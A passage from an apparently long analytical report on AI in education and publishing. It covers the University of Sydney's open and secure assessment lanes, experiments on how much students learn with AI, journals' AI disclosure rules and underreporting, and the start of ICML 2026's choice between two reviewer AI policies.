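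Cost is a large part of the reason. A three-year degree with 24 courses needs 24 secure exams if every course has one, but only three if students take one at the end of each year, as the University of Sydney has suggested. The university's *Education in the age of AI* (2026), a green paper from August, proposes concentrating secure assessments at graduation and at "progression points", where students must show key abilities before going on to harder work. Some early courses would become pass/fail. The university expects to need two or three years to adapt its degrees and is starting with final-year assessments.

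The University of Sydney has suggested giving open assessments more weight, because students work harder for marks and open tasks take up most of their effort. But it has also reported that some disciplines are considering grading only secure assessments and marking open ones pass/fail. Australia's national standards require grades to reflect what students have achieved. A course that bases most of its grade on AI-assisted essays may struggle to meet that requirement, even if a later exam proves that its students are competent.

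### The regulator and other universities

*Assessment reform for the age of artificial intelligence*, guidance from Australia's higher education regulator, TEQSA, sets out two principles. Assessment should prepare students to take part "ethically and actively" in a society where AI is everywhere, and trustworthy judgements about learning require "multiple, inclusive and contextualised approaches". The University of Sydney presents its open assessments as meeting the first principle and its secure assessments as meeting the second. When Sydney planned its changes for 2025, TEQSA had not yet published rules on how to show compliance, and universities have adopted different arrangements.

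The University of Melbourne will require secure methods for at least 50% of the assessment in every subject, according to *The off-ramp*, an essay by an Australian university teacher who opposes the two-lane policy. This rule gives employers some assurance about each subject, but it requires many more secure assessments than a rule for whole degrees. With a 50% weight alone, a student who scored 100 for coursework and 10 in the exam would still pass with a final mark of 55.

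Curtin University, in Perth, advises staff not to prohibit AI in unsupervised work because they cannot reliably detect its use. From January 2027, each Curtin degree must choose whether to secure its outcomes course by course or across the degree.

Other institutions leave more room to restrict AI. Monash University Malaysia's *Academic integrity* makes academic staff responsible for telling students about any restrictions on AI and how to acknowledge its use, so individual courses can apparently still limit it. Oxford bans AI by default in work that counts towards a final mark, as the first section described. The Australian National University consulted its staff in 2026 on three options, according to IT之家's *为防AI作弊，澳大利亚高校重新拥抱口试和线下考试* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Guardian. One option would require students to state where they had used AI in each assignment.

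Schools in New South Wales, Sydney's state, are reducing unsupervised work instead. The NSW Department of Education's *New rules for schools on AI in take-home HSC assessments* (2026) limits schools to one take-home task for the final school certificate, worth at most 15% of the marks the school awards. A limit like this reduces the marks pupils can gain by cheating, even if the cheating goes undetected, but it also gives them less practice at long pieces of independent work.

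### What Sydney has reported so far

Sydney does not appear to have published any comparison of marks, misconduct, staff workload or student opinion before and after the change. Its misconduct figures date from when the ban was still in force. City Hub's *Sydney University Revokes 13 Degrees Amid Contract Cheating Surge* reports more than 5,000 breaches in 2023, including 940 cases of contract cheating, in which a student gets someone else to do the work. The University of Sydney's *Academic integrity* page says that breaches fell in 2024, when 5% of coursework students were involved in a reported case. The university's integrity office suspected that staff were missing or not reporting many other cases. In March 2026 the page still directed readers to the 2024 report for the latest trends.

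Newer misconduct figures would be weak evidence. Having AI draft an essay usually broke the rules in 2024, but by late 2025 it was allowed if the student acknowledged it. Reported breaches could therefore fall sharply even if students' behaviour did not change. The counts also depend on how hard a university looks for breaches. Cases of plagiarism and misconduct at the University of New South Wales rose by 43% in 2024, according to Noise@UNSW's *UNSW's rising academic misconduct*, while the University of Sydney's fell. Pass rates in secure assessments would be a better measure, if the exams stayed equally difficult from year to year.

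It is also unclear how much work Sydney has moved under supervision. Universitas 21 (2025), a network of universities, reported that Sydney was reclassifying about 25,000 assessments in July 2025. But the university told staff that it aimed to fit existing assessments into the new categories that semester and redesign them later. The rules for essays therefore changed well before most students could have noticed new exams, and the share of secure assessments probably stayed near 15% at first. During such a transition, a university has lifted its ban but does not yet have many of the tests meant to replace it.

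Sydney offers only predictions about workload. The university expects in its green paper that staff and students will save time because only a few assessments will need securing. It had earlier acknowledged, in advice to staff, that each secure assessment takes a lot of work and that the burden will grow. Neither document estimates the hours involved.

Reports from other Australian universities suggest the transition is hard on staff and students. According to IT之家, some courses at the University of Queensland scheduled oral exams in the evening or at weekends, and students complained. A teacher at the Australian National University said that less than two weeks before the semester began, one of its colleges issued new guidance encouraging in-person exams, with almost no training. Another teacher there supported tighter assessment but thought universities were changing in a panic. These are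 individual complaints, and nobody has measured how common they are.

### What paper exams cost

Gu, Santo and colleagues (2026), in *To Police or to Guide*, interviewed 13 computer science instructors at nine American institutions about their AI policies. Nine had adopted paper exams. One explained that students had used ChatGPT on their laptops during quizzes even though teaching assistants were watching. Nine of the 13 said enforcing AI rules was not feasible. One who had stopped restricting AI said, "I can only have a policy if I can enforce it."

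Paper exams restored some of the instructors' confidence in their marks. Several had taught students with perfect homework who could barely answer a test question, and one described scores of 100% on assignments and 10% on tests. In that instructor's course, students now fail if they score below 50% across all the exams. Another instructor counts exams for 65% of the mark, so a student with those scores would get about 42%.

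The exams also saved instructors some of the time they had spent looking for cheating. One instructor had reviewed recordings of students' typing, some of them hours long, and had time to report only a quarter of the suspected cases. Another stopped looking once assignments counted for little of the grade.

However, supervised exams also had drawbacks. An instructor who suffers from test anxiety disliked imposing exams on students but saw no alternative. Students who write code on a computer all term also need practice writing it by hand. Another instructor estimated that this would take three to five sessions, and there was no time to plan them. Without that practice, an exam partly measures how well students cope with an unfamiliar format.

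Gu and colleagues' main criticism is that paper exams protect the marks without helping students learn. Students who discover in the final exam that they learned nothing because they relied on AI have no time left to change. Some instructors therefore set early tests that count little toward the final mark. One lets students who struggle review the questions with staff and try again a week later. Another found that talking openly about good and bad uses of AI made students more willing to admit using it, a benefit of permission that would not show up in the number of misconduct cases. But the study records the impressions of 13 instructors and did not test whether any of these methods improved learning.

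Supervision may also become less reliable. Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) reports a case in New Zealand that one expert called "the tip of the iceberg". Suppose hidden glasses would raise an unprepared student's exam mark from 10 to 90. By the rule from the contest with 100 entrants, a penalty of 100 marks would deter this student only if invigilators caught at least 80% of wearers. A university that relies on a few secure exams therefore needs to supervise them very well, because students who have learned nothing have the most to gain from cheating.

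### What students learn when they may use AI

Permission is easier to defend if students still learn when they can use AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, by Contractor and Reyes, reports a supervised experiment at Middlebury that tested this. The 211 students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some were randomly chosen to be allowed to use AI. Everyone then took a test without AI. About a week later, nearly all returned for a second test and essay, again without AI.

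On the first day, students without AI answered 56.3% of the questions correctly, and those who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later, the group without AI averaged 50.0%, and the AI group scored 3.9 points higher. If AI had no effect, a difference as large as 3.9 points would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the evidence for a lasting gain is suggestive but not firm.

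The researchers also read the students' conversations with ChatGPT. Some students used it to "augment" their work, mostly by asking it to explain concepts, while others used it to "automate" the work by having it write for them. The table compares each group with the students who had no AI, in standard deviations. A gain of 0.2 would move an average student past about 8% of the others.

| Use of AI | Share of AI users | Essay, day 1 (AI allowed) | Test, day 1 | Essay, a week later | Test, a week later |
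|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented | 61% | +0.09 | +0.34 | +0.23 | +0.24 |
| Did both | 27% | +0.89 | +0.58 | +0.25 | +0.28 |
| Automated | 9% | +1.50 | +0.29 | −0.14 | −0.24 |

Students who had AI write for them submitted by far the best essays on the first day, but their advantage was gone a week later. A lecturer who graded the first essays as open assessments would have given the highest marks to the group that retained least.

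The automated row is based on very few students. If half of the 211 could use AI and two-thirds of those did, 9% is six or seven people. They chose how to use AI, so they may have differed from the others in other ways, such as how much they cared about the topic. The experiment also gave students 35 minutes whether or not they used AI, and most took all of it, but a student at home can stop as soon as the essay is finished.

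Other experiments support the distinction between the two kinds of use. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 of them and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations from AI. They also found six that randomly steered some learners towards using the same AI tool as a tutor, and test scores rose in four. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two chatbots on about 1,000 high-school students in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Students who had practised with an ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower in a later exam without it than students who had never had one. A version designed as a tutor, which gave hints instead of answers, almost eliminated the harm. *ChatGPT acts as a “cognitive crutch” that weakens memory, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) reports another experiment, in which people who had studied with ChatGPT remembered less when tested weeks later.

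Sydney's lecturers can use a tool called Cogniti to build tutors that withhold answers, but in an open assessment they cannot stop a student from using an ordinary chatbot instead. The students who most need such a tutor may be the least likely to choose it.

In the Middlebury model of why students delegate work to AI, students care about both what they learn and how good their essay is, and they hand the essay to AI when its version is good enough compared with their own. Better AI and higher rewards for a good essay therefore both lead more students to delegate. Making open assessments pass/fail would weaken the temptation, but by Sydney's reasoning it could also reduce students' effort.

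Students' opinions are a weak guide to these effects. In the experiment, students who had not used AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the second test by 25.5 points, more than six times the measured effect. Students who had been allowed to use it guessed 3.0 points, close to the measured effect.

### Disabled students, working students and exam stress

Allowing AI in unsupervised work can help some disabled students. Morgan (2026), in *AI-proofing assessment could leave disabled students behind*, argues that AI tools are part of how many disabled students learn. A student who relies on AI to organise a draft can do so in Sydney's open assessments without asking for an exemption, but may do worse in the secure ones.

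*The off-ramp* argues that the secure lane will undo decades of progress on inclusion. Most secure formats require students to perform live under time pressure, which puts students with dyslexia, ADHD, or impaired vision or movement at a disadvantage and makes others severely anxious. Universities can adjust the conditions, but students usually have to disclose a disability and provide medical proof, and many prefer not to. In-person assessment is also harder for students who live far from campus, work or care for others.

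Replacing written exams with oral ones doesn't remove the problem. Hurst (2026), in *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn’t competence*, warns that oral exams will penalise students who stammer if examiners mark fluency instead of understanding.

A defender of the policy replied in a comment on *The off-ramp* that a secure assessment can take forms other than a single exam in a silent hall, allow several attempts and offer feedback, and that the supervisor may also be there to help. Sydney says that adjustments for disabled students must be a priority in secure assessments. It wants open assessments to suit nearly everyone from the start, for example by keeping an online quiz open for a week and allowing repeated attempts.

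Allowing a second attempt at each exam protects students who know the material but have a bad day. Suppose that such a student has a 5% chance of failing any exam and has to pass one at the end of each of three years. The chance of failing at least one is 14%, and a second attempt at each reduces it to less than 1%. But second attempts also let more unprepared students through. If an unprepared student has a 20% chance of passing any single attempt, the chance of passing all three exams rises from about 1% to about 5%.

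That calculation works only if bad days are random. A student with severe exam anxiety or dyslexia will have the same difficulty at the second attempt, and so needs a different format rather than another try. The reply also doesn't solve the problem of attendance. Sydney itself thinks that remote assessment is close to impossible to secure in the long run, and suggests that online degrees use placements, intensive in-person sessions or exam centres. Each of these requires some students to travel or take time off work.

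Assessing whole degrees partly addresses the critics' concerns, because a student with caring duties could arrange three trips to campus more easily than 24. Melbourne's rule for every subject burdens such students more. But with fewer exams, each one matters more, which is hard on anxious students.

Unrestricted AI creates its own inequality, since some students can pay for better tools. *Evaluation in the Age of AI* describes a survey of 20 lecturers and students in which about 45% had noticed that students with paid subscriptions produced clearer work with fewer errors. The University of Sydney gives all students free access to Microsoft's Copilot, and iTnews' *University of Sydney to roll out ChatGPT Edu to students* reports that it will also provide ChatGPT. A university that permits AI can supply it to everyone, which would make little sense under a ban.

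### Narrower skills and academic freedom

Critics also fear that the two lanes will change what students learn. *The off ramp*, a companion essay by the same author, argues that students will do their open work with AI and so will not have practised what they must do without it in exams. It cites research in which students who began writing essays with a language model did much worse when they later had to write without one.

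Sydney replies that students know the exams are coming and can choose to practise without AI, and that lecturers should teach them when to do so. The green paper goes further and calls for independent practice without AI early in a degree, before students use it for harder problems. The Middlebury results suggest that students who use AI as a tutor will be reasonably prepared. They don't suggest the same for students who have AI do the work for them, and the policy relies on those students realising their mistake before the exam. Early tests worth few marks, like those set by some instructors in Gu and colleagues' study, would help more than advice.

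Exams can also narrow a degree, because they cannot easily test work that takes weeks. At Sydney a dissertation is an open assessment, so by itself it no longer proves what a student can do alone. Sydney's solution is to follow long projects with a supervised conversation or short supervised tasks. These can show whether students understand what they submitted, but they are weaker evidence of whether students could have planned and carried out the research themselves. Secure assessments can also include AI, as in Sydney's example of an architecture student who uses image tools in a supervised meeting with a mock client.

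*The off ramp* argues on grounds of academic freedom that teachers should be free to tell students not to use AI, even without any means of enforcing it, as an agreement between teacher and class. It compares Sydney's reasoning to legalising murder because some murders go unsolved. Liu and Bridgeman reply that Sydney's policy gives teachers and students more freedom, because teachers can concentrate on guiding students and students can decide how they learn.

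The comparison with murder fails because every murder that a law prevents is a gain, whereas an unenforced ban on AI in marked work leaves the students who obey it worse off, like the honest contestants. But the critic is right that a request without a penalty can change behaviour. Two-thirds of the participants in Gächter and colleagues' experiment waited at the traffic light.

Sydney's lecturers can still advise students to avoid AI in a particular task, but they cannot make it an offence to ignore that advice. This limit matters less if open assessments are pass/fail, because a student who follows the advice then loses little. A teacher could ask a class to write a weekly page without AI, leave it ungraded and explain that the exam will test the same skill. Some students would ignore the request, but they would gain no marks over those who followed it.

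## Do authors disclose AI use when journals permit it?

The University of Sydney requires students to acknowledge AI use in open assessments, but outsiders cannot look up how many do. Journals have a similar rule for authors, and anyone can count the declarations in published papers. Some publishers have also counted the disclosures authors make to editors when they submit a manuscript.

### How journals came to permit AI

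OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within weeks some researchers had listed it as an author of their papers. In response, *Science* editor-in-chief Holden Thorp announced in the January 2023 editorial "ChatGPT is fun, but not an author" that the journal banned AI-generated text and would treat violations as scientific misconduct.

In November 2023, after a ban of about ten months, *Science* began to let authors write with AI if they declared it in the cover letter and the paper, along with the prompt and the version of the tool.

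Most other journals never tried a ban. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, said that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work, and that authors who use one must explain how in the methods section or a similar place. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE, 2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January. Under ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, authors should disclose which tool they used and for what purpose.

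*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025; published in PNAS in 2026) classified the AI policies of 5,114 journals, all in the top quarter of their fields by citation rankings. In January 2025, 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use, 1,529 had no rule on it, 27 banned it and two allowed it without requiring disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure, most of which had previously had no rule. One of the two permissive journals, the *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions*, explained that it did not ask for disclosure because its office could not screen for AI use consistently.

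Journals in a single field agree just as closely. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* found that 96 of the 97 neurology journals with a rule on AI required disclosure, and 93 allowed AI-assisted writing. They agreed much less about AI-generated images, which 37 allowed and 39 did not.

Publishers differ in what they exempt from disclosure. The JAMA Network, which publishes JAMA and a dozen other medical journals, asks authors to disclose AI used to "create, review, revise, or edit" a manuscript, but exempts grammar and spelling checks (Matsubara, *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, 2026). In August 2026 it issued new guidance with a table of acceptable and unacceptable uses (NISO, *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors*, 2026). Elsevier wants a separate statement at the end of the manuscript, and the Usher Institute's *Disclosure & Transparency*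 includes its recommended wording. JMIR Publications, which publishes digital health journals, tightened its rules in autumn 2026, as did the two journals described in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

| Publisher | What authors declare | Where | Exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA Network | AI used to create, review, revise or edit content | Acknowledgment section | Checks of grammar, spelling and the like (as of June 2026) |
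| Elsevier | Generative AI used in preparing the manuscript | Separate statement before the references | Basic grammar and spelling checks. AI used in the research itself goes in the methods section |
| JMIR Publications | Any generative AI, including for ideas | A question at each submission, published as a separate section | None stated |
| *JCI* and *JCI Insight* | Which tools did which tasks | A statement in every published paper | None stated |

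### Counting declarations in published papers

He and Bu wanted to compare declared AI use with actual use, which they estimated from vocabulary. Language models favour certain adjectives, such as "pivotal" and "intricate", so the frequency of these words in a large batch of abstracts indicates roughly how much of the batch involved AI.

Suppose "intricate" makes up 1 in 10,000 adjectives in human abstracts and 21 in 10,000 in machine-written ones. If it makes up 5 in 10,000 in this year's abstracts, the machine-written share, *α*, must satisfy 1 × (1 − *α*) + 21*α* = 5, so *α* is 20%. The full method uses all the adjectives together. If adjective *w* has frequency *h*_*w* in human text and *m*_*w* in machine text, and appears *n*_*w* times in the batch, the estimate is the *α* that maximises

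Σ *n*_*w* log[(1 − *α*)*h*_*w* + *αm*_*w*].

This estimate covers a batch of papers and does not identify which ones involved AI. It also cannot distinguish a paper that a model wrote from one whose English a model corrected.

He and Bu applied the method to 5.2 million abstracts from January 2021 to June 2025 and checked it against three others. One counted telltale words and another compared word frequencies with a forecast based on 2021 and 2022. Both correlated closely with the main estimate (0.94 and 0.98), but they also depend on vocabulary, so they would share many of the main method's errors. The AI detector ZeroGPT, which they ran on 30 abstracts a month, matched less well (0.66).

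Estimated AI use rose steeply from 2023, at about the same rate in journals with and without an AI policy. He and Bu rightly conclude that the policies have not slowed the adoption of AI, but more than 99% of the policies they found allow AI, so there was little reason to expect them to slow it. The 27 journals with a ban were too few to analyse separately. He and Bu also did not know when each journal adopted its policy, so some papers may have been written before the policy existed.

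The number of declarations is a better test of a disclosure rule. He and Bu found that 76 of 75,172 full papers published since 2023, or 0.1%, disclosed AI help with writing. Two-thirds of the 76 were in journals with an AI policy, and about 70% of all the journals had one. If about 70% of the full papers were also in journals with a policy, authors in those journals were no more likely to disclose than authors in other journals. That assumption is uncertain because He and Bu could only use papers they could download, most of which came from open-access journals.

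### One declaration for every forty papers

He and Bu also report that in the first quarter of 2025, one paper disclosed AI use for every 40 that showed signs of it. In that quarter, 0.43% of papers disclosed AI use, so the ratio implies that about 17% showed signs of it. The 0.1% disclosure rate is an average over more than two years, and the rate was as low as 0.01% in early 2023.

The ratio is imprecise because it is based on only about 19 declarations, or 0.43% of the sample's 4,513 papers from 2025. Ten more declarations would have changed it to about 27 to 1.

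The estimate also overstates how many authors broke a rule. Some journals had no rule, and others exempt grammar checks, which can leave the same adjectives in an abstract as heavier AI use. A few journals take declarations in the cover letter or submission system, where readers never see them. But the estimate misses authors who remove the words typical of AI.

Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a similar ratio in a single journal using a different method. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, they ran the detector Originality.ai on 7,251 articles published in *JAMA Network Open* between January 2022 and March 2025. It flagged 195 as probably containing more than 10% AI text, and six of those (3.1%) disclosed using AI in the writing. The share flagged rose from zero in the first month to 11.3% in the last. Before AI writing became popular, the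 monthly share was between 0% and 2.2%, presumably because of false positives.

Only 15 of the 7,251 articles disclosed AI help with writing, and the detector flagged six of them. AI use in the other nine may have been too light to trigger it. If most articles written with AI help are like these nine, many more involved AI than the detector flagged.

### Asking authors directly

In April 2024, BMJ Group, which publishes *The BMJ* and dozens of other medical journals, began requiring authors to answer a question about AI use. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, counted the answers for 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 of its journals by November. Authors disclosed AI use in 1,431 (5.7%). The monthly disclosure rate rose from 4.5% in April to 7.3% in October, according to MedPage Today's *How Often Researchers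 Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026).

The JAMA Network has asked a similar question since August 2023. MedPage Today reports that authors disclosed AI use in 3.3% of more than 105,000 manuscripts submitted to its 13 journals up to October 2025. The disclosure rate rose from 1.7% at the start of the period to 6.0% at the end. In both groups of journals, most authors who disclosed AI use said it had improved their language.

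These rates are far higher than those in published papers. BMJ Group's 5.7% is 13 times the highest quarterly rate that He and Bu found. The two samples cover different fields and years, but *JAMA Network Open* allows a comparison within one journal. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues' *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, an early version of the JAMA study, reports that authors disclosed AI use in 4.1% of manuscripts submitted to that journal between September 2023 and May 2025. Wolfrath and colleagues found disclosures in 0.2% of the journal's published articles.

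Part of this gap comes from how the researchers counted. About half of the published articles appeared before the journal began asking about AI use, so the rate since then may be nearer 0.4%. Wolfrath and colleagues also left out AI used for code or figures, while the submission figure includes every use. Across the 13 journals, language editing and drafting made up about 58% of declared uses. If the same was true of this journal, about 2.4% of its submissions declared help with writing, still six times 0.4%. Selection may explain some of the rest, since AI use was disclosed more often in manuscripts that were rejected or withdrawn before review than in those that editors accepted or sent back for revision. Some disclosures made at submission may also have been left out of the printed acknowledgments.

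A compulsory question has several advantages over a rule in the author instructions. Every author sees it while already filling in forms, and nobody has to decide where in the paper to put a declaration. An author who wants to hide AI use has to give a false answer instead of saying nothing. The answer also goes to an editor first, and an author may find it easier to admit AI use to an editor than in a permanent public record. The data do not show which of these matters most, because neither publisher tested different versions of the question on different authors.

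Most researchers who used AI apparently did not disclose it, even when asked directly. *Authors self-disclosed use of artificial intelligence in research submissions*, an earlier version of the BMJ Group study, cites surveys in which between 28% and 76% of researchers say they have used AI in their research. If 28% of the manuscripts had involved AI, about one user in five disclosed it. The share who disclosed could be higher, because the surveys ask whether a researcher has ever used AI, not whether they used it on a particular manuscript. The early version concluded that mandatory questions "may have only limited value".

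The rising rates don't show that authors became more honest either. AI use was also growing, so the same proportion of users could have been disclosing it throughout.

### Confusion about what counts

Authors may fail to disclose AI use because they don't know they should. JAMA requires authors to disclose using AI for editing, but not for checking grammar. Matsubara, a Japanese obstetrician who writes about medical publishing, tested this distinction by asking a model to "edit" a manuscript and to "check grammar, spelling, and similar". The results were nearly identical. He notes that chatbots asked to check grammar often offer to improve clarity and flow, and that few writers refuse. He argues that after many rounds of revision, an author may not remember which phrases came from the model.

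This was one author's informal test, but editors seem to find the boundary difficult too. *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* reports interviews with 18 editors of health education and general medical journals, which revealed unclear thresholds for when disclosure is necessary and how much detail is sufficient.

In The Scholarly Kitchen, a publishing blog, Avi Staiman gives further reasons why authors do not disclose AI use. He runs a company that provides services to authors and says he has trained more than 30,000 researchers in using AI. Some authors do not realise that software such as Microsoft Office now includes AI. Others object to the work of disclosure, which ranges from writing a sentence for some journals to providing a record of every relevant chatbot conversation for others. One young researcher told him that he reports AI use only when it does something he could not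 have done himself. Under that rule, a capable writer could have a model draft a whole paper without reporting it.

Confusion better explains why authors don't disclose light editing than why they don't disclose drafting. In the JAMA data, authors disclosed AI use in 3.3% of manuscripts, and 5.5% of the declared uses were for drafting, so only about one manuscript in 550 had a declared use of AI for drafting. An author who had a model draft a manuscript is unlikely to mistake that for a grammar check. Either such authors were very rare or most of them didn't disclose it. The detector flagged 11.3% of *JAMA Network Open* articles in March 2025, which suggests the second, though not conclusively, because detectors also flag heavily polished text.

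### What admitting AI use costs

Staiman thinks authors keep quiet about their AI use mainly out of fear. Several editors and reviewers handle a manuscript, and one who dislikes AI may be enough to get it rejected. He also finds that many researchers trust their own use of AI but regard other people's as cutting corners. His company gets a growing number of requests from clients willing to pay to have the signs of AI removed from texts they wrote or translated with it, even though most journals allow such use.

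Experiments outside publishing suggest that the fear is reasonable. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments in *The transparency dilemma* (2025), in which people judged professors, managers, analysts, designers and investment funds that did or did not disclose AI use. Disclosing AI use consistently reduced trust. For example, students had about 16% less trust in a professor who admitted grading with AI. Changing the wording of the disclosure did not remove the effect, which was smaller but still present among people who liked technology.

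They found the same loss of credibility whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so a journal cannot expect to remove it by making every author answer a question about AI use. They also found that people were trusted even less when someone else exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves. Disclosure is therefore the safer choice for the few authors who are likely to be exposed.

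Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll found a similar penalty in the workplace in four experiments with 4,439 participants, also published in 2025. People expected colleagues to think less of them for using AI, and participants did rate AI users as less competent and less motivated. In a hiring experiment, the penalty depended on whether the managers used AI themselves.

Butler and colleagues found no such loss at Microsoft, where nearly all the reviewers used AI, so the loss may shrink as more editors and referees use AI themselves. None of these experiments tested how referees treat a manuscript, and Matsubara knew of no direct evidence on that in June 2026.

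The JAMA submissions are only weak evidence that editors penalise disclosure. Manuscripts with declared AI use did worse, but that could be because editors held it against them or because weaker manuscripts were more likely to involve AI. Corresponding authors from countries where English is not an official language were more likely to disclose. If editors penalise disclosure, the penalty falls mainly on people who needed help with English, while authors who hide the same help avoid it.

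### Nobody checks

Roy Perlis, an editor at the JAMA Network and lead author of its study, told MedPage Today that AI use was "absolutely underreported" and that journals have to trust authors, as they do for other disclosures. Staiman reports that some authors risk not disclosing AI use because publishers rarely look for signs of it and seldom question the signs they could find.

Glynn (2024), in an analysis updated in November 2025, examined 768 examples of suspected undeclared AI use in the academic literature. Journals had corrected an extremely small minority of them after publication, often inadequately. These cases were easy to spot because authors left visible traces. Authors who remove such traces face even less risk, so they benefit from hiding AI use even if readers discount disclosed work only slightly.

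### Narrower duties and clearer forms

*Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure in Research* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026) proposes a draft standard, released for consultation in July, that would require authors to disclose AI use that "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement" or otherwise substantively influences the research or its reporting. Authors would ask whether another researcher in the field would reasonably need to know about the AI use to understand or assess the work. Spelling, grammar, polishing and formatting would generally be exempt, though many small uses could add up to one that authors should disclose.

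At BMJ Group, 1,431 authors disclosed AI use, and 399 of them reported a purpose other than improving their writing. If only those 399 had needed to disclose, the disclosure rate would have been 1.6% instead of 5.7%, without anyone being less honest. Editors would also have had fewer trivial declarations to read, and the remaining ones would have been more informative.

Bradford, in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, reports Glynn's view that journals should end the exemption for "light editing" because it has no clear boundary. Glynn calls failure to disclose "a lie" and compares it to hiding a conflict of interest. Ending the exemption would remove one excuse for not disclosing, but it would also require authors to disclose tools that few people think of as AI. In a comment on Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026), a reader who dictates with voice recognition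 software because of a disability resented the idea that journals might class it with chatbots. If nearly every author had to disclose something, disclosure would carry little stigma, but it would also give readers little information.

The draft standard's threshold also depends on the author's own judgement, so it does nothing about authors who understand the rule and ignore it. Weaver and colleagues acknowledge that editing considered routine in medicine may matter in philosophy. A journal could reduce the confusion by giving examples, as the JAMA Network has tried to do with its table.

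A structured form can also clarify what a missing declaration means. Weaver and colleagues point out that a paper without one may currently mean that the authors did not use AI, used it in minor ways, hid a substantial use, or never considered the question. They propose 18 categories of task, from generating ideas to editing, and ask whether journals should require a statement even from authors with nothing to disclose, as many already do for conflicts of interest. The *JCI* journals now require a statement in every paper. JMIR Publications asks about AI use again whenever authors resubmit, which also covers use during revision.

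The BMJ Group and JAMA figures suggest that compulsory questions help, probably most with authors who would otherwise forget or overlook the rule. There is less reason to expect a signed statement to stop authors who intend to lie, because the evidence for signed pledges has held up poorly. Weaver and colleagues also list drawbacks, such as extra work for authors and the risk that singling out AI increases the stigma of using it.

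### Can a journal promise not to penalise honesty?

Some journals have told authors that disclosing AI use will not count against them. Jackson and colleagues, who edit the *JCI* journals, write that there should be "no 'penalty' for using AI" and that they only want to understand how authors used it. Matsubara wants every journal to state that permitted and disclosed use does not affect acceptance. He compares this with journals that charge some authors for open access and promise that payment does not influence editorial decisions.

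Wiley welcomes "the thoughtful use of AI tools" but lets each editor decide whether a particular use was appropriate, so an author who discloses AI use cannot be sure how the editor will react.

A journal's promise not to penalize disclosure binds its editors, but not the referees they consult or the hiring committees who later read the paper. Schilke and Reimann's results suggest that some of these readers will trust the author less whatever the journal says. A journal could protect authors better by keeping the declaration from referees until the decision and then publishing it with the paper, except when AI shaped the analysis, because referees need to know that. It could also publish acceptance rates for similar manuscripts with and without a declaration, so that authors could see whether it was keeping its promise.

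### Retracting papers that hid AI use

Journals can punish authors who conceal AI use. JMIR Publications considers it academic misconduct to submit a paper written largely by AI without disclosing it. COPE's *Retraction guidelines*, updated in September 2025, go further because they cover papers that are already published. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* quotes their recommendation to retract papers for "any form of misrepresentation", with "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence (AI)" listed as an example alongside fraud and fictitious authorship.

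COPE also states that the purpose of retraction is to correct the literature and "not to punish the authors". Retraction is meant for papers whose findings readers cannot rely on. If a model invented the references or the data, both principles favour retraction. It is less clear what an editor should do about a sound paper whose authors hid that a model polished their English. Read literally, the passage on misrepresentation would cover this case, but retraction would remove reliable results from the literature over something that some journals do not require authors to disclose. A correction that adds the missing disclosure would fit COPE's stated purpose better.

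Retraction also requires clear evidence, according to Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*. When an editor is unsure, COPE suggests considering an expression of concern, a published notice that warns readers of a possible problem. A chatbot's stray remark left in the text can be clear evidence, but a detector's flag on a fluent paragraph rarely is. Journals could act faster on the obvious cases, as Glynn urges, which would at least give careless authors a reason to disclose.

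The threat of retraction may also discourage authors from telling the editor when they learn after publication that they should have disclosed AI use. Journals could treat a voluntary late disclosure as a correction and reserve retraction for papers with unreliable content or deliberate deception. But few authors are likely to come forward unless they think someone might find out, as with the American taxpayers who had Swiss accounts.

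## What happened when peer reviewers chose between a ban and limited use?

A journal that asks authors about AI use has only their answers and the manuscript as evidence. A conference can gather more evidence about its reviewers because it supplies the papers they read and can mark the files. ICML marked its files in 2026, when it let authors and reviewers choose between two rules on AI.

ICML had banned language models in reviewing the year before. Submissions had grown from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, and to find enough reviewers the conference required each submission's authors to nominate one of themselves as a reviewer. These "reciprocal reviewers" had their own papers under review, so ICML could threaten to reject those papers.

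### The two policies

Policy A banned language models at every stage of reviewing, and ICML excused only inadvertent use, such as using a search engine or spelling checker that happens to run on one. Under Policy B, reviewers could give the paper to a "privacy-compliant" model, one that keeps users' data for a limited time and does not train on it. They could ask it to explain concepts, find related work and polish their prose, but not to summarise the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors, or outline or write the review. ICML suggested reading the paper with the model's help, writing the summary and judgement without it, and then using the model again to polish the text.

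Reviewers said whether they preferred Policy A, preferred Policy B or would accept either, and ICML then assigned each of them one policy for all their papers. A paper could go to reviewers under both policies unless its authors required Policy A. Authors who required Policy A also had to accept it when reviewing, which helped to supply enough reviewers for it.

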